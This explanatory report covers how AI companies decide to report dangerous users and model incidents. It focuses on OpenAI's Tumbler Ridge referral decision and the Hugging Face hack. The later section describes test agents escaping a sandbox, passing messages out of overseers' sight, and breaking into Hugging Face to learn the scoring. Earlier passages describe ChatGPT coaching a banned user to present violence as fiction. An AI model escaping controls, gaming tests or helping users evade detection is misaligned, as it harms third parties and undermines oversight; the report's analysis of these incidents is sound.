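# Voluntary and regulator-enforced safety reporting by AI companies

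## What is a safety reporting threshold, and who sets it?

A safety reporting threshold is a rule for deciding when a danger is serious and certain enough for a company to report it to someone outside the company. Airlines, hospitals and drug makers have worked under such rules for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to them and have so far written many of their own.

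AI companies make two kinds of safety report. A user referral goes to the police and concerns a person whose conversations with a chatbot suggest that they may hurt somebody. DW reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned one such user in June 2025 but told nobody because the account fell short of its reporting threshold. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The other kind of report goes to a government or the public and concerns a model incident, in which the AI system itself did something dangerous or unauthorised. In the best-known example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped its controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

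There is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both user referrals and model incident reports. A referral exposes a private person to the police because of what they typed, whereas an incident report mostly exposes the company.

### The parts of a threshold

Arguments about thresholds tend to be about how dangerous is dangerous enough. A working rule has to settle more than that:

- The triggering event, meaning what sort of thing counts at all. In August 2025 OpenAI's rule covered threats to other people and left out self-harm, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*.
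- The required certainty. OpenAI now notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a phrase from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
- Who decides. Any OpenAI employee can flag a model incident, but the safety and alignment teams determine whether the public hears of it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.
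- The deadline. California allows 15 days for a critical incident and 24 hours where someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, write Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.
- The recipient. After one of its agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report.
- The penalty for silence. California's law on AI developers allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, CNA notes in a guide to American disclosure rules. A company that ignores its own policy faces no set penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission might pursue it for misleading consumers.

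A company can tighten one of these and leave the others unchanged, as OpenAI did with its referral rule. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a user who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in February that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. By April OpenAI had dropped the "may" from its published wording and wrote that it notifies law enforcement. These changes lowered the required certainty, but OpenAI's own staff still decide, the April post gives no deadline, and the company faces no consequence for getting a case wrong unless someone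 sues.

### Three arrangements

OpenAI's referral rule is a voluntary standard. The company writes it, applies it and can change it without anyone's permission. This has advantages, because the company holds the conversations and logs and can fix a bad rule within months. It can also report incidents that no statute requires it to report. In September 2026, OpenAI published six model incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a model had worked out an answer with code. When a user asked for the source, the model uploaded a file to the internet to have something to cite. Legislatures are unlikely to classify this as a catastrophe, but it is still useful to know about.

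Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is applying its reporting rule well, or sometimes whether it has one. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two police referrals within six weeks by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and found no published threshold for either. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own site, so the count warrants some caution. A company can also discover after a model incident that its rule did not cover it. OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and chose not to disclose it. CNA reports that OpenAI later explained that the episode was not a security incident and promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity of that sort.

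Under a statutory duty, the company no longer writes the reporting rule, but it may still judge which incidents meet it. Suppose a law requires developers to report critical incidents, but no official ever asks to see the ones a developer classed as non-critical. The company then still decides, case by case, what the government hears about, and nobody outside the company can see when it decides wrongly. If a leak or lawsuit later reveals an omission, the company will have broken the law as well as embarrassed itself. That risk gives it some reason to report, but how strong a reason depends on how often omissions come to light.

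The remaining arrangement is a duty enforced by an independent regulator, a public body separate from the companies and protected from ministers' direction. The regulator can check a company's reporting by reading the files on unreported cases and questioning the people who decided not to report them, and it can order changes and impose penalties. Access to unreported cases matters most, because a regulator that only receives reports has to rely on the company to learn whether it is being candid. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful AI models, has used some of these powers. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the office already had a report from OpenAI in that case, and dealing with an incident it had never heard of would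 be much harder.

### Why "mandatory" does not mean "effective"

The easiest place for lawmakers to get a reporting threshold is the industry. If Canada had written OpenAI's 2025 test into law word for word, the company's reviewers would have read the Tumbler Ridge account, found no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary's phrase for what was missing), and complied with the law without reporting the account. Loosening the rule afterwards would have taken an act of Parliament.

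A law can also set a worse reporting threshold than a sensible company would. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, cites research on state data breach laws. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

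A vague rule favours whoever applies it. Wei and Heim describe car makers who responded to unclear demands from the American road safety regulator for documents about defects by giving confusing answers and denying that the problems had anything to do with safety. One of them later recalled cars for exactly the problem the regulator had identified. AI law already has this weakness. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether EU law obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack at all, and they find that no AI break-out so far has clearly met the definitions in American state laws.

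Canada's Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots, leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). One member of Parliament defended this by saying that settling everything in the text would take a 1,500-page bill, a claim Geist finds implausible. There is a decent argument for leaving technical detail to regulations, since AI changes faster than statutes do. But if the bill passes, companies would have a duty with no defined threshold until those regulations are written.

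### False alarms and missed cases

A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report about a person or event that posed no real danger. A missed case is a real danger that the company saw, or could have seen, and did not report.

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous people but reports more harmless ones, because the two look alike. A novelist, a frightened teenager and a future killer may all ask a chatbot about school shootings. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack someone. A strict rule flags five of the ten, plus 0.5% of the harmless accounts, which is about 50 people. A looser rule flags nine of the ten, plus 5% of the harmless accounts, or about 500 people. The looser rule finds four more attackers but adds about 450 false alarms, which means more than a hundred police visits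 to people who had done nothing for each extra attacker found. Real attackers are so rare that even a very accurate rule would produce mostly false alarms.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and people inside OpenAI disagreed. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where investigators wanted far more than the 15 to 30 referrals the company typically made each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company raised a serious concern about the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced.

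OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is a yearly rate of over 800, more than 25 times the older figure. The looser criteria presumably explain much of the rise, though better detection or more users could have contributed. Neither figure shows how many of the people referred were dangerous, so the rise could mean many fewer missed cases, many more false alarms, or, most likely, some of each.

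Even the company may never find out whether it was right not to refer a user to the police. OpenAI chose not to refer a teenager in Texas who had role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. OpenAI may have missed a real threat that has not yet led to violence, or it may have rightly avoided a false alarm. Referrals are also hard to judge, because if the police step in and no attack follows, nobody can be sure that one was coming.

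One way to reduce both errors at once is to get better at distinguishing cases that should be reported from those that should not. OpenAI now asks mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. If their judgement is good, they make these decisions more accurate wherever the threshold is set.

The tradeoff looks different for model incidents. A false alarm takes up some of an official's time and causes the company some embarrassment, but it doesn't send police to a stranger's door. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can bury important reports under trivial ones. But they also make a strong case for collecting near misses, which are incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. A threshold that requires death or injury would lose nearly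 all of that information. It therefore seems reasonable to set a much lower threshold for model incidents than for user referrals.

### Accountable to whom?

A company can be accountable to a regulator or to the public. Accountability to a regulator means answering questions from officials who can demand evidence. The company can show these officials things that nobody should publish, such as a user's private messages or an unfixed security hole. Accountability to the public means publishing enough for customers, journalists, researchers and voters to judge the company's conduct.

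Regulatory oversight and public reporting can exist without each other. A regulator might know everything about a company's referrals but disclose nothing, leaving the public to trust the regulator instead of the company. Or a company might publish plenty while no one has the power to check it. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, which will be voluntary. The figure of 200 referrals already shows the limits of voluntary reporting because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline to compare it with. Readers would want to know at least how many accounts staff reviewed and something about what the police found.

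Wei and Heim observe that systems for learning from mistakes and systems for punishing them usually need opposite designs, because people report less when they expect to be fined. Fear of bad publicity may well discourage reporting too.

### Who sets which threshold in December 2026

In the United States and Canada, companies still set the threshold for user referrals. Canada's Bill C-34 would create a commission with the power to issue guidance on when chatbot companies should contact the police, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*. The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in late November, and the bill is expected to change, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Responsibility for setting the threshold is more mixed for model incidents.

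| Where | Kind of report | Who sets the threshold | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal level | Model incident | The company; no general federal duty | None | CNA |
| California | Model incident | State legislature | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Fischer and Presta |
| New York and Illinois | Model incident | State legislatures, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Fischer and Presta |
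| EU | Model incident | EU legislators, with non-binding guidance from the Commission | "Without undue delay" | Fischer and Presta |
| US | User referral | The company | None in OpenAI's policy | OpenAI |
| Canada | User referral | The company; the proposed commission could issue guidance | None in OpenAI's policy | Mondaq |

The Canadian entry will not change soon. If Parliament passes the bill, setting up the regulator should take another 18 months, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

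## What happened when OpenAI decided for itself which users to report to the police?

The Tumbler Ridge attack is the best-documented case of an AI company deciding not to report a user. OpenAI described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, employees gave the Wall Street Journal an account less favorable to the company, and survivors and bereaved families are challenging the decision in court. These accounts mostly agree on the order of events but differ on how worried OpenAI's safety staff were and who overruled them.

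### June 2025

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police.

The policy question was easy. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's first report. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) adds that one scenario was a mass shooting at a real, famous shopping mall, with the user as the attacker. She later told ChatGPT that the scenario hadn't been real.

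About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and wanted to alert the authorities, Mint reports, but the company's leaders decided only to ban the account.

OpenAI has explained the decision in two slightly different ways. A spokesperson told the Journal that the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified credible and imminent *planning*. If reviewers were looking for planning, they were applying a stricter test than the one the spokesperson described, because planning has to show up in what the user typed. A reviewer can estimate risk from everything in the conversation, including the user's age and state of mind.

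It is also unclear which part of the test the account failed. If Mother Jones is right, the user had named a target and the scenarios involved guns, so the most likely reason is timing, or that OpenAI believed she was making it all up.

The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral, and that leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon also denied that the people making these decisions fail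 to prioritise safety. Neither denial settles whether the safety team recommended a referral. The plaintiffs want the internal record of the decision, which should show whether it did.

OpenAI was still working out its referral criteria that summer. At the meeting where investigators and lawyers clashed over privacy, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to decide on the criteria. Mint describes two of them. OpenAI had told the police about a Tennessee high-school student whose chats looked like preparation for an attack on a school. It did not report the teenager in Texas, who had uploaded photos of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and pictures of classmates he wanted to imagine killing.

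Presumably OpenAI treated the Tennessee case as a plan and the Texas case as a fantasy, though the Texas teenager had a target and apparently a weapon. Plans and fantasies are hard to tell apart in a chat log, because a chatbot will turn almost anything into a story if the user asks.

The Texas transcripts were also embarrassing for OpenAI because ChatGPT had played along for hours and advised the teenager on where to enter the building. Referring him would probably have meant showing the police those exchanges, and Mint reports that some employees were frustrated by the company's reluctance to share such cases with the authorities. No direct evidence shows that OpenAI decided any of the ten cases to avoid embarrassment. But a company that chooses which transcripts the police see has a conflict of interest whenever its own product's responses were bad, even if everyone in the meeting cared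 only about privacy.

### The second account

According to Mother Jones, the banned user soon returned to ChatGPT with a second account and told the chatbot about the ban. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI would have flagged the earlier material and suggested that she present violent content as fiction. Over the next eight months she discussed firearms and homemade explosives and fantasised about becoming a notorious killer. On the day of the attack, she used the account to ask about the timing of earlier school shootings. A second Mother Jones report, summarised in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), describes ChatGPT praising an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later advising her on how to improve it.

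Mother Jones relied on three anonymous sources and material from the user's chat history. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose who its sources were. On December 3, 2026, a judge ordered the release of the chat logs but allowed redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling gives the reporting some support because it shows that the logs contain something of the kind. Readers should soon be able to check the rest, because the court is due to unseal the documents on December 8, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

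OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed the attacker's second account. O'Leary told the government that the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. She did not explain why the system had failed. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged people with deactivated accounts to open new ones.

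Most of the public argument has been about the June decision, but the failure to find the second account may well have mattered more. According to Mother Jones, the later conversations included practical work on weapons as well as violent stories, and they continued until the attack. OpenAI's staff did not know the account existed, so they never considered whether these conversations met any threshold for reporting.

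The episode also shows a drawback of banning someone without telling anyone else. The ban told the user that OpenAI had noticed her, but her family and the police learned nothing. When she told ChatGPT about the ban, it gave her tips on how to avoid being noticed again.

### From the attack to the courts

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating the attack. Later that month, the Journal revealed the earlier ban.

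Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon was disappointed after the meeting because the company had brought no substantial new safety measures. Justice Minister Sean Fraser saw "systemic issues" in how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent, and said the government would legislate if the company did not change quickly.

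The ministers had little basis for judging OpenAI's decision. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the meeting did not cover the details of the case because the RCMP was still investigating, and OpenAI had not given the government the chat logs. Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard, and that wishing the company had reported the user was hindsight. He was more critical of the secrecy because, in his view, nobody should need a minister to summon executives to learn a company's safety policy.

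O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting. Besides describing the more flexible referral criteria, she promised four changes that bear on user referrals:

- direct points of contact with Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who return
- periodic checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to flag possible violence
- work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria, along with "transparency" about referrals

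She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", but she did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before February 10, the June account qualified for referral for some time before the attack, and OpenAI did not go back to it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it were "discovered today", but she did not mention any review of old cases. The cases that the company had debated and declined to refer would have been an obvious place to start.

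In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Within days, OpenAI published its account of how it handles violent users. Harrison Dupré notes that the account did not mention Tumbler Ridge and that it appeared the day before seven lawsuits over the attack became public, when reporters were already asking the company for comment on them.

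Thirty more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on September 2, bringing the total to 37. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases and said it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The claims include negligence, product liability and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI*. The plaintiffs also want the court to order changes at the company. A lawyer for the families said they will ask a jury for at least a billion dollars.

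OpenAI denies the allegations. In mid-September it filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The government of British Columbia is also suing. The attorney general who launched its case left office in November after an election defeat and urged the incoming premier to continue it. In early December CityNews still listed the province among the plaintiffs.

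The December ruling concerned secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI had argued for sealing the logs, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. Privacy is a serious reason not to hand a living user's chats to the police, but it is a weaker reason for sealing the logs when the user is dead and the company raising it is a defendant.

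These lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose more about a referral decision than any government has obtained so far. But they are a biased check on referral thresholds. People sue when a company fails to refer a user and somebody dies, while a teenager who gets a needless visit from the police is much less likely to bring a billion-dollar claim. A company that worried only about lawsuits would therefore tend to refer too many people.

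### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Nobody knows whether a warning to the police would have prevented the killings. The plaintiffs say it could have, and this is plausible. Officers could have visited the attacker's home, asked about guns and spoken to her family. Even if the visit had been inconclusive, the people around her would have known, eight months before the attack, that something was wrong.

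However, a referral in June 2025 could have prevented the attack only if several things had gone right. OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police only after the attack, so the referral would have had to reach officers who could act on it without such a contact. Those officers would have received violent scenarios about a shopping mall from someone who could say she had been writing fiction. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of the worrying material that passes through services like ChatGPT, particularly when it comes from people with mental health problems. Any action the police took would also have had to remain effective until the following February, when the attack took place.

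The value of a referral also depends on what the police and health services already knew about her. Officers who had never heard of her might have treated the report as one odd tip among many. If they already had concerns, a detail in the report might have led them to act, but they might still have done nothing.

OpenAI's decision in June not to report the account may still have been wrong, because a company can't know what the police will do with a referral, and even a modest chance of preventing a mass shooting is worth a great deal. But the deaths alone don't prove that OpenAI's threshold for reporting was too high. Better evidence is that several of its own reviewers wanted to report the account before anyone knew what would happen.

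### How OpenAI decides now

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. It has five steps:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of harm. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and blocklists.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
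3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.
4. A small share of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, go to a deeper investigation in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria".
5. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

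OpenAI handles most cases without involving the police, including most bans for violence. It also did not report the user in the June 2025 case, after staff considered a referral and leaders decided against it.

OpenAI loosened its rule at the fifth step, but by less than the phrase "more flexible" might suggest. It still requires a risk that is both imminent and credible, as it did in 2025, but staff can now find such a risk even if the user has not spelled out a target, means and timing. OpenAI's April wording also refers to "harm to others", where its spokespeople had earlier said "serious physical harm to others". That could widen the rule to cover something like stalking, but OpenAI did not present it as a change, and it may just be looser drafting.

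OpenAI still handles self-harm separately from threats to others. In September 2025 it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The April process instead directs people in distress to crisis services and, in rare cases, alerts the parents of teenagers with linked accounts. The same person can be at risk of self-harm and a threat to others. Mother Jones reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker uploaded photos of harm to herself as well as violent images, and she ended the attack by killing herself. A reviewer who looks only for threats to others could miss part of what makes someone dangerous. The April process should help if reviewers do look at the whole pattern of behaviour.

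OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so outsiders cannot apply them to a case, including Tumbler Ridge, and check whether they reach the same answer as OpenAI. When the logs are public, readers will be able to judge whether they would have called the police, but they still won't be able to test O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would have done so under the new protocol.

A looser rule for reporting users to the police also has no effect on accounts that human reviewers never see. Reviewers see only the users whose conversations the automated systems flag, and those systems have their own threshold. Either these systems or the separate check for returning users apparently missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

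On October 30 OpenAI announced that it would intervene earlier. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI also plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. Telling a parent is far less intrusive than telling the police, and it might have been the better response to many of the cases OpenAI's staff argued over. But it only works if parents receive the alerts, and CNA also mentions a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

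Ending a chat early stops ChatGPT from reinforcing a user's fixation, but it also leaves reviewers with less to read when they decide whether a threat is credible. A user who has learned what ends a conversation can also rephrase, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. OpenAI says it will be more cautious when recent chats contain warning signs, but it has not defined those signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

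### From 30 referrals a year to more than 200 in three months

In the same October post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, the only referral count it is known to have published. At that pace it would make over 800 referrals a year, at least 27 times the old number (800 divided by 30) and perhaps 53 times (800 divided by 15).

The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from people who spoke to the Journal and the newer one from the company, and the two may not count the same thing. Without figures for earlier quarters, it is impossible to tell whether referrals jumped in the spring or have climbed steadily. A single quarter may also not be typical.

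Still, user growth alone can hardly explain a 27-fold increase in referrals. By O'Leary's account, ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in February, and 27 times as many would include most of humanity. OpenAI must be finding many more cases, referring a much larger share of those it finds, or both. So the company did change its behaviour within about a year, without a law requiring it to.

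OpenAI did not say how many accounts it chose from, and we would need that number, among other things, to judge whether its threshold for reporting users to the police changed for the better. Referring 200 accounts would mean the threshold is low if reviewers looked at 400 serious cases, but still very high if they looked at 40,000.

The count also doesn't show what happened after the referrals. The police might have found a weapon and a plan in 50 of the 200 cases, or in none. They might already have known about half of the people. A breakdown by outcome would show roughly how many referrals were false alarms, but OpenAI published none. According to Bot Mutiny, the company linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. A company choosing its own examples will naturally choose successes, and two successes are compatible with almost any error rate in the other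 198 cases.

Missed cases are even harder to count, since many never come to light. OpenAI could look for them by sampling the accounts it banned but did not refer to the police, and checking whether any of those users later appeared in news reports or court records. It could also publish the number of attackers whose ChatGPT accounts it discovered only after the attack, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

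OpenAI can publish regular counts, as its *Trust & transparency* page shows. The page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the current rate of police referrals. That gap is less surprising given that software can match an illegal image against a database of known ones, while no such database exists for sincere threats. The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the same period, so OpenAI now refers far more cases to the police on its own initiative than governments urgently ask it about.

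OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It plans to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems, and to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not said which data it considers relevant. Bot Mutiny notes that the October post did not give the number of chats ended, accounts paused or accounts banned, which would be the obvious figures to include in the report.

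The looser criteria had been in force for at least four months by July 2026, when the reporting period starts. Unless OpenAI chooses to add figures from before the change, readers will not be able to see what effect the new criteria had, which is probably the most useful thing the report could show.

### Biological weapons and other companies' users

A rule about imminent harm fits school shootings fairly well but biological weapons badly, because somebody trying to make one might be months or years from hurting anyone. In July 2026 the Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported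 none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to report them.

Some of these users were probably curious or testing the chatbot. Others may have been researchers, and executives reportedly worried that too many refusals would block health research. It is also disputed how much a chatbot adds to information people can already find. Referring hundreds of users would have caused many false alarms, and no evidence has emerged that any of these users later hurt someone.

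Even so, zero is surprising. One successful biological attack could do far more harm than a shooting, so a sensible threshold would require less certainty before a referral. OpenAI's rule makes no visible allowance for this. The company told the Journal that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, the same test it applies to a threat against a school. In 2026 OpenAI relaxed the evidence needed to show that an attack is imminent, but it still required the attack to be imminent, so a patient person with a serious interest in pathogens could still fall outside the rule.

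According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, users sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the companies largely handled them through internal reviews and account restrictions. American law generally lets each company decide whether a request warrants a suspension, further review or a call to the police.

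Those decisions are even harder to judge from outside than OpenAI's. Anthropic has made police referrals, but Brinsa found no published threshold for them. OpenAI has at least disclosed its basic test and a quarterly figure, but only after eight people had died and the Journal had revealed its earlier decision. Differences between companies matter because someone OpenAI bans can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor's staff won't know the person's history unless OpenAI or the police have warned them.

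## What do AI companies disclose about dangerous model behaviour when no law compels them?

A company can easily keep quiet about a dangerous user, because only its own staff have read the conversations, but it is harder to hide that a model has broken into somebody else's computers, because the victim may notice. That is how the Hugging Face hack came to light in July 2026. Over the next three months the public learned of other incidents involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, sometimes from the companies themselves and sometimes from others.

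### The Hugging Face hack

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox (an environment with no direct route to the internet) and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks to see what the models could do. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

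The agents escaped through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. Once online, they found Hugging Face login details that other people had left exposed and used them to get into the company's systems, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that, between July 11 and 13, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

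Hugging Face caught the intrusion and stopped it. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected odd behaviour on its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

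OpenAI deserves some credit for taking only one day to disclose its involvement. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to the police, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI probably could not have kept its involvement secret for long.

The July 21 announcement also described OpenAI's role a little too favourably. The company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the July 19 alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert without OpenAI noticing. The announcement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but readers could still easily have thought that both companies had caught the attack.

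### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26. It is much more candid than the announcement, particularly about what happened before the hack:

- On May 8, an agent that could not finish its task without the internet tried to get out through the package service and failed.
- On May 12 and 13, agents began using the same service to leave each other messages.
- By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
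- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked the service offline, OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company shut it down, fixed what it had found and told JFrog, the maker of the software, about the flaw.
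- On July 7, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI promptly notified JFrog of a software flaw, but the public learned only after the hack that OpenAI's agents had been getting around their controls since May.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. This is believable, and in some ways more worrying than a cover-up. One team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it again in June, but the information had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

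Even an honest company can't report what its decision-makers haven't recognised. A rule requiring staff to write up near misses for an outsider might have helped here, because somebody would have had to explain on June 27 what the agents were doing and why the test should continue. However, nobody may have read the explanation.

In May, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and then on May 26 they set up a small relay on Hugging Face's platform to help them get online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear when OpenAI found out about it. If anyone at OpenAI knew at the time, they could have given Hugging Face a useful warning in a short email.

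### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI also invited in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as the company's report.

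This investigation was serious in several ways. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but asked the investigators back twice when they needed better data. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI covered roughly $400,000 of AI usage for the analysis. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

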